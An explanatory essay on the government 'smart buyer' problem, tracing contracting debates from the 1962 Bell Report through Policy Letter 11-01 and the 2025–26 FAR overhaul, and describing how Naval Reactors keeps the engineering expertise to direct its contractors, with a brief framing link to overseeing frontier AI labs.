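# Naval Reactors and the "smart buyer" problem: can a government know enough to direct its contractors, and could it do so with frontier AI labs?

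## What is a smart buyer, and how does a government stop being one?

Naval Reactors, a joint office of the US Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the nuclear propulsion plants of the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers, from design to disposal. Private companies do most of the design and construction work, as they do in most American defense programs. Writers on government contracting often cite the office as an exception because its engineers know enough about reactors to direct those companies and overrule them when necessary. These writers contend that many other agencies have lost that ability.

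A smart buyer is a government body that knows what to buy, whom to buy it from and what it has bought. The political scientist Donald Kettl popularized the idea in *Sharing Power* (1994), which examined contracting in federal programs and in state and local government and found that public bodies had often been poor judges of the markets they bought in. Vann (2011), in *Institutional Dimensions of the Government's "Smart Buyer" Problem*, summarizes Kettl's complaint as a failure by governments to equip themselves to answer those three questions. Similar questions now arise about frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments test these models and hope to oversee them without having built anything comparable.

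Kettl thought the questions most pressing where competition is weak. Someone buying office computers can get by knowing fairly little, because many other customers have tried the same machines, prices are public, and a dissatisfied buyer can go elsewhere. Kettl (2016) made the same point about off-the-shelf goods in *Contracting Fairness*, testimony to a House subcommittee. Such goods are easier to buy because both the products and their prices are more transparent. A government that wants something nobody else buys, from the one or two firms able to make it, has no market price to go by and no other customers to ask, so it has to supply that knowledge itself. Kettl's extreme cases were Superfund, the program for cleaning up toxic waste sites, and the Department of Energy's production of nuclear weapons. Kettl warned that without competition, a government that cannot judge its purchases risks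 losing its sovereignty to its suppliers.

The supplier may depend on the government just as heavily. Huitink (2017), in *Three Essays on Public Procurement*, proposes that a government's power over a contractor depends on the number of alternative sellers and the share of the contractor's revenue that comes from that government. In 1958 military sales made up 5 percent of General Motors' business and 99.2 percent of the business of the Martin Company, an aircraft maker. A firm in Martin's position risks losing nearly all its business if it offends its customer. But this leverage helps a government only if it knows what to demand.

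### Contracts and laboratories

Under a fixed-price contract, the parties agree on a price in advance, and the contractor keeps any savings and bears any overrun. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee. Agencies have favored cost-plus contracts for research because nobody can say beforehand exactly what the work will involve.

The weaknesses of cost-plus contracts were already familiar by 1962, when President Kennedy received the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development*, known as the Bell Report after the budget director, David Bell. A company whose costs are reimbursed and whose fee is fixed has little reason to economize. If the agency is pressing for speed, the company will spend the agency's money to get it, and if there is no deadline it may let the work drag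 on. The Bell Report recommended fixed prices wherever feasible, as in late-stage development, and elsewhere fees that rose with lower costs, better performance and quicker delivery. To use a fixed price well, the buyer needs someone to write a good specification before the work starts, and under cost-plus it needs someone to judge along the way whether the hours billed were worth paying for.

The government can also keep technical experts available without hiring them as civil servants. A contractor-operated laboratory is owned by the government and run by a company, university or other contractor. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited several from the Second World War and added more. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a privately run organization, financed mainly by the government, that gives it long-term technical help. An early example is MIT's Lincoln Laboratory,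 which began as an Air Force contract for work on continental air defense. Some laboratories fit both descriptions. In either case the scientists work for the contractor, so an agency may have a first-rate laboratory and still employ few people who can assess its work.

### The case for knowledge inside the government

The Bell Report grew out of alarm at how fast contracting had expanded. Federal spending on research and development was about $100 million a year before the Second World War and was forecast to reach $12.4 billion in fiscal 1963. About 80 percent of the money went to institutions outside the federal government. In July 1961 Kennedy asked for a review that would consider, among other things, how contracting was affecting the government's own capabilities. The heads of the Defense Department, NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission, the three largest buyers of research, took part.

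The Bureau of the Budget concluded that the government should go on relying heavily on outside institutions, provided that management and control stayed with full-time officials answerable to the president and Congress. Bell's group thought this control required competence as well as legal authority. An official who signs a decision without being able to follow the engineering behind it has only formal control, and the group wanted enough technical competence in government that outside advice "does not become de facto technical decisionmaking." They wrote that for contracting to work, the government must first be a "sophisticated buyer" that knows "what it wants and how to get it." They admitted that agencies still knew far too little about how to tell whether they were getting a good product for their money.

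The Bell group thought some work, such as regulation and technical support for choosing contractors, was likely to need federal staff. American law later developed a related category, the inherently governmental function, for work that only federal employees may do. More broadly, the group advised that the government should never lose "a strong internal competence in research and development," however much it contracted out.

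Wernher von Braun, the rocket engineer who then directed NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, gave a more practical version of the argument that September. He told a conference on research management that to spend the taxpayer's money intelligently, NASA had to do "a certain amount of this research and development work ourselves." Otherwise its ability to set standards, evaluate proposals and later evaluate the contractors' performance would not be "up to par." His argument implies that supervisors lose their skill unless they also do some of the work. Von Braun was defending his own center, which did a good deal of engineering in-house. In another statement from its early years, NASA described a different philosophy, which limited in-house activity to supervising, integrating and administering contracts, apart from a small amount of specialized research.

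In his 1966 book *In the Name of Science*, H. L. Nieburg called this in-house competence the government's "yardstick." Defenders of the military laboratories, including Don DeYoung, later used the word to mean the collective competence of government scientists and engineers who do research and development themselves. They are a much smaller group than the acquisition workforce, the officials who manage procurement programs and rely on them for technical advice. That advice is supposed to have three qualities that are hard to buy together: technical authority in the ordinary sense, familiarity with the agency's mission, and accountability to the public. A contractor's engineers may have the first two, but they answer to a company with something to sell.

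The submarine USS *Seawolf* is one of the defenders' best examples. During its construction in the 1990s, the contractors chose a titanium alloy for the torpedo tube doors, and the Navy's program office approved it. The choice seemed reasonable because the tubes were unusually large and the alloy promised the strength of steel at about half the weight. Under some conditions, however, seawater and stress together can crack such alloys, sometimes very quickly. The Naval Research Laboratory had measured this in the 1960s, but nobody asked its experts. The Navy discovered the danger only because a hinge pin of the same alloy broke while workers were straightening it in a hydraulic press. A panel of government scientists then found that the doors could have failed catastrophically at the pressure hull.

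*Seawolf* is mixed evidence for the yardstick. Government scientists did know something vital that the contractors had missed. But the Navy had that knowledge all along and came to use it only by luck, so employing experts was not enough. Kettl had suspected something similar, and blamed part of the smart buyer problem on barriers to sharing information within agencies. Vann followed this up in five case studies and found that program, contracting and budget offices each have their own rules and habits, which can pull a purchase in different directions.

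### How the knowledge drains away

Hollowing out is the loss of a public body's own technical knowledge as work and experienced staff move to contractors. An agency seldom intends this. It contracts out one task because a company can finish it sooner, then another because its own people are busy. The Bureau of the Budget warned that a series of contracts, "each wholly justified when considered on its own merits," could begin to erode the government's ability to manage its research.

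Governments often contract out their best work. By 1962 contractors seemed to be getting the more significant and interesting assignments, while government laboratories were left with routine missions. Government scientists also had to evaluate the growing number of contractors and train some of the contractors' less skilled staff, with no extra positions to make up the time. Engineers in this situation read test reports and sit in reviews, but design and test less and less themselves. *Stop Outsourcing Know-How*, a 2004 opinion article in Government Executive, argues that this loss of practice does the damage, because engineering competence has to come from "doing," not "watching."

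People who want to do engineering then have good reason to leave, and in 1962 they had financial reasons as well. Many officials who ran major research programs earned substantially less than the university and company employees who carried out subordinate parts of them. Contractors also offered better facilities, and their scientists could often advise an agency's leaders directly, which the agency's own scientists frequently could not. The Bureau of the Budget found that the government had failed, for at least ten years, to attract or keep its share of the people it needed, from promising new PhDs in mathematics and physics to experienced weapons engineers and laboratory directors.

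With few specialists left, the agency starts to depend on contractors for advice as well as products. It asks them what to specify, which design is sounder, and whether a failed test matters. The advisers may be competent and honest, but the agency has no independent way to check their advice, and some of them have a stake in the answer. Bell's group supported the rule that a firm advising on a weapon should not then compete to build it. The group also pointed out that nonprofit advisers have interests too, beginning with the survival of their institutions.

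Eventually the agency cannot tell good advice from bad, and it may not notice because it still has plenty to check. The Bureau of the Budget observed that agencies without adequate technical criteria tend to check whether work follows administrative and fiscal procedures instead of examining its substance. Such an agency can keep its contract files in order and still accept a bad design. It is also likely to contract out even more work. One of the most serious effects Bell's group described was that contracting gave the government an alternative to repairing its own laboratories, so the laboratories' weakness became a reason to use contractors again.

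The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it in 1962 was mostly testimony. Bell's staff collected questionnaires from 10 agencies and 71 laboratories, universities and contractors, and interviewed people at 28 establishments. They did not compare the results of programs that had strong in-house staffs with those that had weak ones, and some of their informants stood to gain from the higher federal pay that the Bell group recommended. A subcommittee of the Defense Science Board (1962) did its own investigation and largely agreed with the Bell group, whose findings it had also reviewed.

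The response to the Bell Report suggests that an agency can reverse the process. In his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, Kennedy (1962) approved the report and urged Congress to bring federal salaries closer to private ones. Pay improved, agencies gained more freedom to create senior research posts, and the defense laboratories became noticeably better at attracting first-class people. The improvement did not last. Between 1969 and 2000, the share of work that laboratories placed with contractors rose from 26 to 50 percent in the Navy and from 38 to 65 percent in the Army. The Defense Department also cut its laboratory staff by 36 percent between 1990 and 2000. We cannot tell from these figures alone whether the department bought worse weapons as a result.

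### Does a buyer need to know how to make the thing?

Steven Kelman, in *Remaking Federal Procurement*, holds that it does not. Kelman ran the Office of Federal Procurement Policy from 1993 to 1997 and led the Clinton administration's effort to cut procurement rules. A government that contracts for computers, schools or job training, he argues, need not know how to produce them. It needs to do three other things well:

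- develop a business strategy, which means specifying what it wants and choosing a suitable form of contract and incentives
- select the right suppliers
- administer the contract once both sides have signed it

These skills correspond closely to Kettl's three questions. Kelman endorses the phrase "smart buyer" and goes further, arguing that agencies that spend most of their budgets on contracts should treat managing them as a core competence and a central concern of their leaders. By his figures, contracts absorbed 78 percent of NASA's budget and 94 percent of the Department of Energy's. He disagrees with von Braun about what a good buyer needs to know.

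The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a guidance kit for bombs, supports Kelman's case. After the Pentagon dropped many of its military specifications and some of its oversight of subcontractors, manufacturers could use ordinary commercial technology, and the price was half or less of earlier bids for the same item. Corporate practice also gives him some support. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), companies keep internal "smart buyer" offices to handle purchasing across the firm, and they may hire an outside advisory firm where they lack expertise. Kelman concedes one large gap in his reforms, which did little about contract administration, the stage at which a buyer finds out what it has bought.

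His critics think he has the emphasis wrong. According to Government Executive, no system has ever failed because of an administrative breakdown, while many have failed because of bad decisions and incompetent technical oversight. That claim is too sweeping. The Office of Personnel Management, for example, paid a company for background checks partly by the number of security clearances it approved, and investigators later found that the company had been certifying unfinished investigations as complete. Kettl uses the case as an example of poor contract management. A better incentive would have helped a great deal, and it is hard to see what an engineer would have added.

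Kelman's position is weaker for products like a submarine reactor. Computers, schools and job training, his examples, all have many buyers and many suppliers. The first item on his list is to specify what the government wants. For a reactor, that is an engineering task, because whoever writes the requirements has to know what the materials will withstand and what the crew will need when something breaks. So the two camps agree more than they seem to about office computers, and disagree most about products that only the government buys and few firms can sell. The remaining dispute is whether people can learn to specify and judge such a product without having worked on one.

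The most useful evidence would come from agencies with strong engineering and weak contract management, or the reverse. Stories of failure can't settle the question, because a program in trouble is often weak in both. If von Braun was right, an agency that loses its engineers but keeps its contracting staff should start to make worse technical decisions, especially about products without a competitive market. If Kelman is right, agencies that design contracts well, choose suppliers carefully and administer contracts firmly should do well whether or not their own staff could build the product. A fair comparison would also have to account for how hard the work is, because agencies with the hardest technical jobs may be the ones that keep their engineers.

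Little research comes close to this standard. *What to Buy* (2013) covers more than 200 service contracts behind 120 federal information technology investments. It tests whether five features favored by policy or accepted practice, including the type of contract, the extent of competition and the program manager's qualifications, were associated with better official ratings. None had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings. Nearly 70 percent of the experts interviewed were unsurprised, and the senior executives among them repeatedly raised the difficulty of defining requirements. The result counts against the idea that the right type of contract can make up for a buyer's uncertainty about what it wants. It does not directly support von Braun, because the agencies' technical competence was not among the five features. Official ratings are also an imperfect measure of success.

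Long-serving leaders are a third possible explanation. Huitink studied four successful weapons programs and found evidence that such leaders had helped. They protected their programs from rivals for funding, which let their teams set modest goals and finish development before starting production. One of the four was JDAM, whose success Kelman credits to fewer specifications and lighter oversight. Both explanations may be true, but four successes with no failures for comparison cannot show how much either one mattered. It is similarly hard to separate the effects of expertise and long tenure at Naval Reactors, which has both expert engineers and directors who serve unusually long terms.

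## Which work must the US government keep for its own employees?

Congress and the White House have tried to limit the smart buyer problem partly by reserving some work for federal employees. Most of these rules determine who may make a decision for the government rather than whether that person knows enough to make it well. Guidance from 2011 addresses that second question most fully, but nobody can enforce it in court.

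The main statute, the Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998, defines a function as inherently governmental if it is so "intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must carry it out. This wording is nearly circular, so Congress added detail. Inherently governmental functions involve discretion in applying federal authority, or value judgments in making decisions for the government. Examples are binding the United States by contract, protecting its interests through diplomacy or military action, and controlling federal money. The definition normally excludes routine internal work, such as running cafeterias and mail rooms, as well as gathering information and giving advice. The exclusion of advice matters most for a technical agency, because a contractor can do nearly all the engineering and present the result as a recommendation.

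The Act requires agencies to list the commercial work their own employees do, and it defines inherently governmental functions mainly to exclude them from that list, not to protect in-house expertise. The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014) recounts that the bill began as the Freedom from Government Competition Act. The bill was meant to make agencies comply with Circular A-76, an Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directive that favors buying commercial services from private companies.

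Under the current version of Circular A-76, from 2003, agencies classify everything they do as either inherently governmental or commercial. The circular allows an agency to hold a competition for commercial work, comparing private bids with the cost of using its own staff, organized as efficiently as possible. Congress has blocked new competitions since 2009 through a series of spending laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Agencies* (2026) cites an independent review that found the A-76 process had contributed to problems at Walter Reed Army Medical Center between 2001 and 2007.

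The circular has only two categories, with no separate one for work that a company may lawfully do but that the agency's own staff must still know how to do. Calculating the stresses in a reactor vessel, for example, could count as commercial work. An agency could contract out every such calculation without breaking the rule, and end up with no employees who can check one.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide rulebook for purchasing, turns the definition into instructions for contracting officials. It bans contracts for inherently governmental functions and lists examples, including deciding what to buy, awarding contracts, ordering changes to a contractor's work and accepting or rejecting its products. Before an agency asks for bids on a service, an official must state in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental.

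### The 2011 policy letter

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2009, Congress told OMB to produce a single definition of an inherently governmental function, and criteria to help agencies keep "sufficient organic expertise and technical capacity" to carry out their missions and oversee contractors. OMB's Office of Federal Procurement Policy responded with *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). The office mistakenly addressed the letter only to civilian agencies. A correction, listed in Justia's *Executive Office of the President February 13, 2012* (2012), clarified that it also covers defense agencies.

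The letter keeps the FAIR Act's definition and adds two tests. Work is inherently governmental under the "nature of the function" test if it involves the sovereign powers of the United States, such as arresting people or sentencing them to prison. It is inherently governmental under the "discretion" test if whoever does it can commit the government to one course of action when others are available. A contractor may still exercise discretion if existing policy sets the range of acceptable decisions and officials provide meaningful oversight and have the final say where necessary.

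The discretion test also covers contractors who never formally decide anything. A contractor's role may be so extensive, or its draft so close to a finished government document, that the official who approves the work has no real choice. To avoid this, an agency needs enough trained staff to make "independent and informed evaluations" of the contractor's work. The procurement office explained that approval cannot be a "rubber stamp" from an official who depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and cannot consider alternatives.

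Some work is "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions. A contractor may do it, but could easily drift into making the government's decisions. Examples include drafting regulations, preparing technical evaluations of bids and helping to assess another contractor's performance. The Pentagon delegated much more than this to lead systems integrators, the contractors it hired to manage whole acquisition programs. Agencies must give special consideration to using their own employees for closely associated work. If they use contractors instead, they must guard against conflicts of interest and assign enough qualified employees with the expertise "to administer or perform the work." Because of the word "or," people who can manage the work but have never done it would qualify, so the requirement doesn't settle the dispute between Kelman and von Braun.

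The letter's most important addition is the critical function, which is work an agency needs in order to perform its mission effectively and keep control of it. Contractors may do some or even most of this work, provided the agency has "sufficient internal capability." In practice the agency needs enough employees with the right training and experience to do several things:

- understand its own requirements
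- come up with alternatives to what a contractor proposes
- oversee the contractor and answer for the result
- keep critical operations going if the contractor defaults, with its own staff or another company

Under the letter, agencies have to judge case by case whether they have enough people, taking into account their mission, the complexity of the work, the strength of their existing technical and acquisition staff, and the damage a contractor's default would do. Some commenters on the draft wanted a standard list of critical functions, but the procurement office refused because the same task can be critical to one agency and incidental to another. It offered two examples, neither in engineering: analysis of burdensome tax laws for the Internal Revenue Service's taxpayer advocate, and mediation by the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service.

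The refusal was reasonable, but it leaves each agency to judge its own competence. An agency that has lost its best engineers may overestimate how well the remaining ones understand a contractor's work. The office also rejected a "principal-agent" test, proposed by a few commenters, which would have reserved work for federal employees wherever the government would have serious trouble controlling an outsider who did it. The office expected this test to identify much the same functions as the other tests and to cause more confusion.

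### A reactor design change

Suppose an engineer at a private company drafts a change to a submarine reactor's cooling system, and a federal engineer approves it, much as Naval Reactors approves its contractors' designs.

Under the FAIR Act, the company may write the draft because it is a recommendation, but a federal employee must give the approval because it commits the government. The FAR leads to the same result, since its list of inherently governmental functions includes ordering changes and accepting a contractor's products. The FAIR Act's definition of an inherently governmental function does not require the signer to understand the change. The FAR, in the revised text in *FAR Overhaul*, requires agency heads to ensure "effective official control" over contracts, but that phrase is too general to settle how much engineering the signer must know.

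The policy letter is stricter. Drafting a design change involves no sovereign power, and the company may choose between, say, two arrangements of valves as long as the federal engineer can overrule the choice. But if the engineer can't follow the heat calculations, or receives the drawings the afternoon before the shipyard needs an answer, the company has in effect made the decision. The letter warns about this kind of time pressure, and about work that the government lacks the knowledge to supervise. So the discretion test, properly applied, already requires the person who signs off on the change to understand it.

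The critical-function rule applies to the agency as a whole. Reactor design is critical for an office responsible for naval reactors. Suppose the office has only one reviewer, who thoroughly understands this change and retires next month. The reviewer's approval is informed and passes the discretion test, but the office would probably still lack sufficient internal capability, because nobody left could propose a different cooling system or help another company take over the work.

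Having the legal authority to decide is therefore very different from having the competence to decide. An authorized federal employee's signature supplies the authority, but the main safeguard for competence is the policy letter, which states that it creates no enforceable rights and no grounds for challenging an agency's action. If an agency lost its reactor engineers and kept approving designs, a company or a member of the public could not use the letter to overturn the approvals in court. The rules discourage the purely formal control that worried the Bell group in 1962, but they do not reliably prevent it.

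### Does the critical-function rule bring too much work in-house?

The draft letter drew comments from more than 30,350 respondents, almost all of whom sent form letters. About 30,000 signed one that complained of excessive outsourcing and asked the government to treat critical and closely associated work as inherently governmental. About 240 others warned that the policy would discourage agencies from making full use of private companies. Many respondents feared that small businesses would lose contracts as agencies took work back, a practice known as insourcing. Several also complained that the draft did not explain how to compare the cost of federal employees with that of contractors.

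The Office of Federal Procurement Policy replied that it expected no widespread shift away from contractors. Once an agency has enough capability to stay in control, it should decide who does the rest of the critical work based on cost. An agency that depends too heavily on contractors should plan to hire or train people, but the office thought many agencies could solve the problem by spending more on contract management. It also told agencies to give work contracted to small businesses a lower priority when choosing what to take back, unless the work was inherently governmental or the agency was at risk of losing control.

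That addresses the fear of wholesale insourcing, since the letter lets contractors keep most critical work. It is less convincing on cost. A staff that can challenge a contractor's engineering is expensive because it duplicates some of what the contractor knows, and the office put off deciding whether agencies needed more guidance on comparing costs. Better contract management is not always a cheaper substitute, because extra contract managers can help an agency keep track of its invoices but not judge whether a cooling system will work.

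Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether agencies have judged their own capability honestly. The FAIR Act requires agencies to list work that a company could do, but the Congressional Research Service describes these inventories as often dated and sporadic, and notes that the Defense Department's inspector general last issued one in fiscal 2017. Even a complete inventory would not show whether the agency still had people who could judge that work.

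### The rules in 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the FAR that would keep only the provisions required by statute or sound procurement. Agencies adopted interim versions before the formal rulemaking through "class deviations", which replace the published regulation. In December 2025, for example, the Department of Energy instructed its contracting offices to follow the new text on service contracts (*PF 2026-11 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 37*, 2025).

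The rewrite of FAR Part 7 kept the ban on contracting out inherently governmental functions. Schwabe's *Part 7* (2025), a law firm's line-by-line comparison, shows the list of examples almost intact in plainer language. The drafters deleted the subpart on Circular A-76 competitions, which Congress had already blocked. The procurement office had promised in 2011 to help write the policy letter into the regulation, but 14 years later the old Part 7 still lacked both a category for critical functions and some of the letter's additions to the list of inherently governmental functions, such as combat.

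Part 37, which covers service contracts, now has a separate subpart on inherently governmental functions. The text in *FAR Overhaul* requires agencies to assign "sufficient qualified Government employees" to oversee contractors whose work could encroach on government decisions. The drafters removed a more general statement about ensuring that trained officials are available. In *Class Deviation No. 2026-00001* (2025), a Treasury Department memorandum, Sharpe explained that such statements were covered elsewhere in the FAR or described inherent responsibilities of the acquisition workforce. The practical loss may be small, but the remaining text, which is about keeping contractors from making the government's decisions, does not require an agency to be able to propose alternatives or replace a contractor that defaults.

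Permanent rules are still being written. In June 2026 the FAR Council (2026), the group of agencies responsible for the regulation, sought comments on a proposed rule covering Parts 7 and 37, in what OMB (2026) called the first of three releases. Comments were due by July 23, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), and the proposals gave no date for final rules. Some proposals materially change the interim policies, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026), so the final wording could differ. Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) reported that work on the overhaul was continuing in October.

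The policy letter appears to remain in force. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still treated the letter's definition of an inherently governmental function as OMB's current one. The critical-function rule therefore seems to survive as guidance rather than as part of the regulation that contracting officers use every day.

The federal staff cuts of 2025 made that guidance more important and harder to follow. The capability test depends on an agency's current staff, so an agency that loses people can start to fail it without signing a new contract. Under the letter, agencies are supposed to consider how staffing limits and budgets affect their ability to have federal employees do reserved work, and to act if they fall short. The usual remedy is to hire or train people, which is difficult for an agency under orders to cut staff.

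The Defense Department went further in April 2025, when its deputy secretary wrote in a memo that functions that are not inherently governmental should be priorities for privatization. Some commentators expect the memo to affect amenities on military bases, such as commissaries, which could be privatized with little harm to the department's technical judgment. But much critical engineering work is not inherently governmental either, so a manager who used only that test to choose what to privatize could lose the expertise that the policy letter directs agencies to keep.

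## How does Naval Reactors know enough to direct its contractors?

Naval Reactors was training its own reactor engineers decades before the 2011 policy letter told agencies to keep enough capability for their critical functions. It recruits engineers early in their careers, teaches them reactor engineering, and tries to keep the best until they retire. Each engineer is answerable for decisions about part of a propulsion plant.

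NASA (2003) described these methods at length in a progress report on the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange, which compared the agency's human spaceflight programs with the Navy's submarine programs. NASA's team met Naval Reactors staff several times between October 2002 and June 2003, with a break after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. The board that investigated the accident also used Naval Reactors as a model. A Naval Reactors official helped prepare the report's description of the office and vouched for its accuracy, so it is a good guide to the office's rules but a weaker one to how closely engineers followed them.

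### A small office and two large laboratories

In 2003 Naval Reactors had about 380 people at its headquarters in Washington, 300 of them engineers, and 240 more in field offices at laboratories, shipyards and contractors' plants. About 70 of the field staff worked at each of its two main laboratories, Bettis, near Pittsburgh, and Knolls, near Schenectady, New York. Contractors run both laboratories, which work only on naval reactors. Together the laboratories employed about 5,500 people, most of them scientists and engineers. Naval Reactors had about 620 federal staff in total, or about one for every nine laboratory employees.

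The ratio is only a rough guide, because some of the 620 were not engineers and many of the field staff oversaw shipyards, not laboratories. The laboratories had about 18 employees for each engineer at headquarters. Both ratios leave out Bechtel Plant Machinery, the contractor that buys nearly all the hardware except the reactor core, along with 30 to 35 critical suppliers and the six shipyards that build or repair nuclear ships. Four of the shipyards are public, so many of the people whose work Naval Reactors directs are government employees.

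The laboratories have grown since then. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that includes Naval Reactors, put their combined staff at over 6,100 in about 2013. By December 2024 it was nearly 8,000, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), and the six shipyards had about 70,000 employees, many of whom presumably never work on a reactor. The number of naval reactors had meanwhile fallen from 103 to 97. To keep the one-to-nine ratio, Naval Reactors would now need about 900 federal staff.

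The budget gives only part of the current staff count. The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $71.8 million for program direction, which covers federal employees and their expenses. That is about 3 percent of the $2.39 billion total. The $71.8 million would pay for 246 full-time positions at headquarters and the laboratory field office, up from an average of 230 in fiscal 2025. Salaries and benefits come to roughly $243,000 per position. Nearly a third of the total request is for construction, mostly of a facility in Idaho for handling spent fuel. Program direction is about 4.4 percent of the rest.

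These figures leave out what the Navy pays for. The Department of Energy's request counts only its own staff, but Naval Reactors also employs naval officers and Navy civilians. If the office is still about as large as in 2003, the Navy pays for some 60 percent of its people. The Navy also funds some of the technical work, including the electric drive of the new Columbia-class submarines, according to the office director's testimony to a Senate subcommittee (Houston, 2026, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*). The laboratories' operator has separate contracts with the Navy and the Department of Energy. In 2018 they were worth a combined $30 billion or so over ten years if the government took up every option, according to Seapower's *Naval Reactors Awards Naval Nuclear Laboratory Contracts to Fluor Marine Propulsion*. So 3 percent is the share of one department's budget that goes to federal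 staff, and the full cost of the government's expertise is higher.

### Why Rickover wanted engineers in charge

Soon after the Second World War, the Navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover and several other officers and civilians to the government laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn about reactors. Scientists understood the theory of nuclear power, but nobody had the materials, components or manufacturing methods needed to put a reactor in a submarine. In 1948 the Navy made Rickover head of a new nuclear power branch. The branch hired Westinghouse in 1949 to work on a reactor cooled by pressurized water, and General Electric in 1950 to find out whether a design cooled by liquid metal would suit a ship. Some of the Oak Ridge group joined Rickover's staff, along with engineers from elsewhere in the Navy and new graduates.

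The government's engineers had therefore studied reactors before they hired companies to develop one. They kept learning alongside the contractors and had two competing designs to compare. The pressurized-water reactor went to sea in USS *Nautilus* in 1955. The liquid-metal reactor followed in 1957 in USS *Seawolf*, four decades before the submarine of the same name with the titanium doors. It worked, but experience at sea favored pressurized water, which the Navy has used in all its later nuclear ships. An agency has a harder job if it starts building expertise when its contractors are already years ahead.

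Rickover ran the program until 1982 and argued throughout for putting technical people in charge of technical work. In 1959 he told a House subcommittee that it was "an absurdity on the face of it" to expect a former ship's captain without the necessary scientific and engineering training to take charge of complex technical matters. He thought much of the trouble in weapons programs began with this expectation. Acquisition Talk's *Why aren't more acquisition offices run like Naval Reactors?* quotes the testimony alongside a similar complaint from 1970 by David Packard, a deputy secretary of defense, who wanted experts in development and production to manage new weapons. Both men criticized the military custom of giving such jobs to officers with experience in other fields.

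Rickover also said that responsibility "can only reside and inhere in a single individual," who may delegate it but cannot get rid of it. He argued that if nobody can point to the person responsible when something goes wrong, then nobody was ever really responsible. This view strengthens the case for technical managers, because it makes little sense to hold one person responsible for a decision that person cannot understand. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Rickover (1979), in *1979 Rickover Testimony (5/24/1979) on Safety Philosophy*, turned from the program's basic principles to technical competence and then to responsibility.

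The 1959 argument shows why the person in charge should understand the engineering, but not why that person should work for the government. A contractor's chief engineer might have all the training Rickover wanted. The case for a federal employee depends on accountability, which defenders of government laboratories think contractors lack.

Rickover's control over companies came from personal power as well as knowledge. In the foreword to Duncan's official history, *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), a submarine officer who had worked with Rickover since the 1940s admired his results but described his methods as domineering and often cruel. Rickover personally controlled large contracts, had devoted supporters in Congress, and could get an executive fired. Companies may have obeyed him partly out of fear. NASA's description is useful because it dates from 21 years after he retired, when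 the office had to rely much more on its procedures.

### How the engineers learn and stay

Most technical and financial staff at headquarters start as naval officers. Engineers need suitable coursework and good grades, and three senior members of the office interview each candidate before the director does. Those who get in commit to the program for five years. They take a basic course on reactors, then spend six months at the Bettis Reactor Engineering School, which gives them a common grounding in naval nuclear engineering, before further training. After five years, their managers assess them and offer the best the option to stay on as naval officers or become civil servants.

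The director also interviews officers who want to operate reactors in the fleet, and Houston still sees hundreds of them. It is hard to tell how much these interviews contribute. According to the foreword to Duncan's book, Rickover's were notorious for their insults and seldom touched on nuclear engineering, and the candidates he turned down were as good as those he took. His staff had already screened them all. If that is right, the earlier screening and the later training probably did more to produce capable officers than his interviews did.

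Technical training extends beyond the people who approve designs. In 2003 every manager at headquarters, including the director of public communications, had a qualification in nuclear engineering or a related field. A manager with that background can question an engineer about a decision and understand the answer.

Some of this knowledge comes from the contractors. The engineering school is named after the Bettis laboratory, and headquarters often asks the laboratories to train its staff in technical subjects and in methods of investigating failures. This could make the government dependent on the contractors it supervises. Naval Reactors limits the risk by setting the requirements itself and by giving its engineers years of practice in applying them, but those engineers may still pick up the laboratories' blind spots.

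Rotation gives headquarters staff a closer view of the work. Senior people from Washington run the field offices, and many later return to take the top management and technical jobs. A section head who has spent several years at Knolls knows which tests the laboratory's engineers find difficult and whose judgment they trust. Most field staff at shipyards are naval officers who operated nuclear plants as enlisted sailors.

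The director, a four-star admiral, has an eight-year term, which in 2003 was the longest fixed term in the US military. A director who expects to stay that long will probably still be there when a new design runs into trouble. Frank Bowman served from 1996 to 2004 and Kirkland Donald from 2004 to 2012, but John Richardson left before the end of his term, in 2015, after about three years. The civil servants and senior officers below the director provide much of the continuity.

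Naval Reactors also tries to record the reasons for its decisions. Its technical specifications cover every aspect of design, construction, operation and maintenance, and engineers revise them as they learn from the fleet. The office encourages staff to write "Why?" documents that explain particular choices. For example, if a specification calls for two valves where one looks sufficient, an engineer might remove the second to save money unless a document explains that the first could stick after an explosion. In 2003 one laboratory was planning to videotape talks by experts close to retirement. The office had also begun to designate specialists in processes such as welding, casting and heat treatment, who work at the laboratories and other contractors and advise the whole program.

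The staff also study other organizations' accidents, because the program has never had a reactor accident. In 1996 Knolls began running a three-hour seminar on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, covering both the failed rocket seals and the engineers' objections before the launch. By May 2003 more than 5,000 people in the naval program had taken it. NASA's team attended the 143rd session with 15 senior NASA managers, and later acknowledged that NASA had no comparable recurring training in safety decisions for its project managers.

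### A design change, from proposal to approval

Naval Reactors uses these methods together when a laboratory proposes a change. Suppose engineers at Knolls want to use a different valve in a submarine's cooling system. They must write their recommendation without first asking headquarters what it would accept. Otherwise they might recommend what they expected headquarters to want, and the government would lose the independent opinion it was paying for.

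Specialists at Knolls in the related fields review the proposal first. If any disagree, the letter must set out their objections and explain why the laboratory did not accept them. The laboratory's general manager must discuss any objection that concerns reactor safety. Knolls then sends the letter to headquarters, with copies to interested people at the other main contractors.

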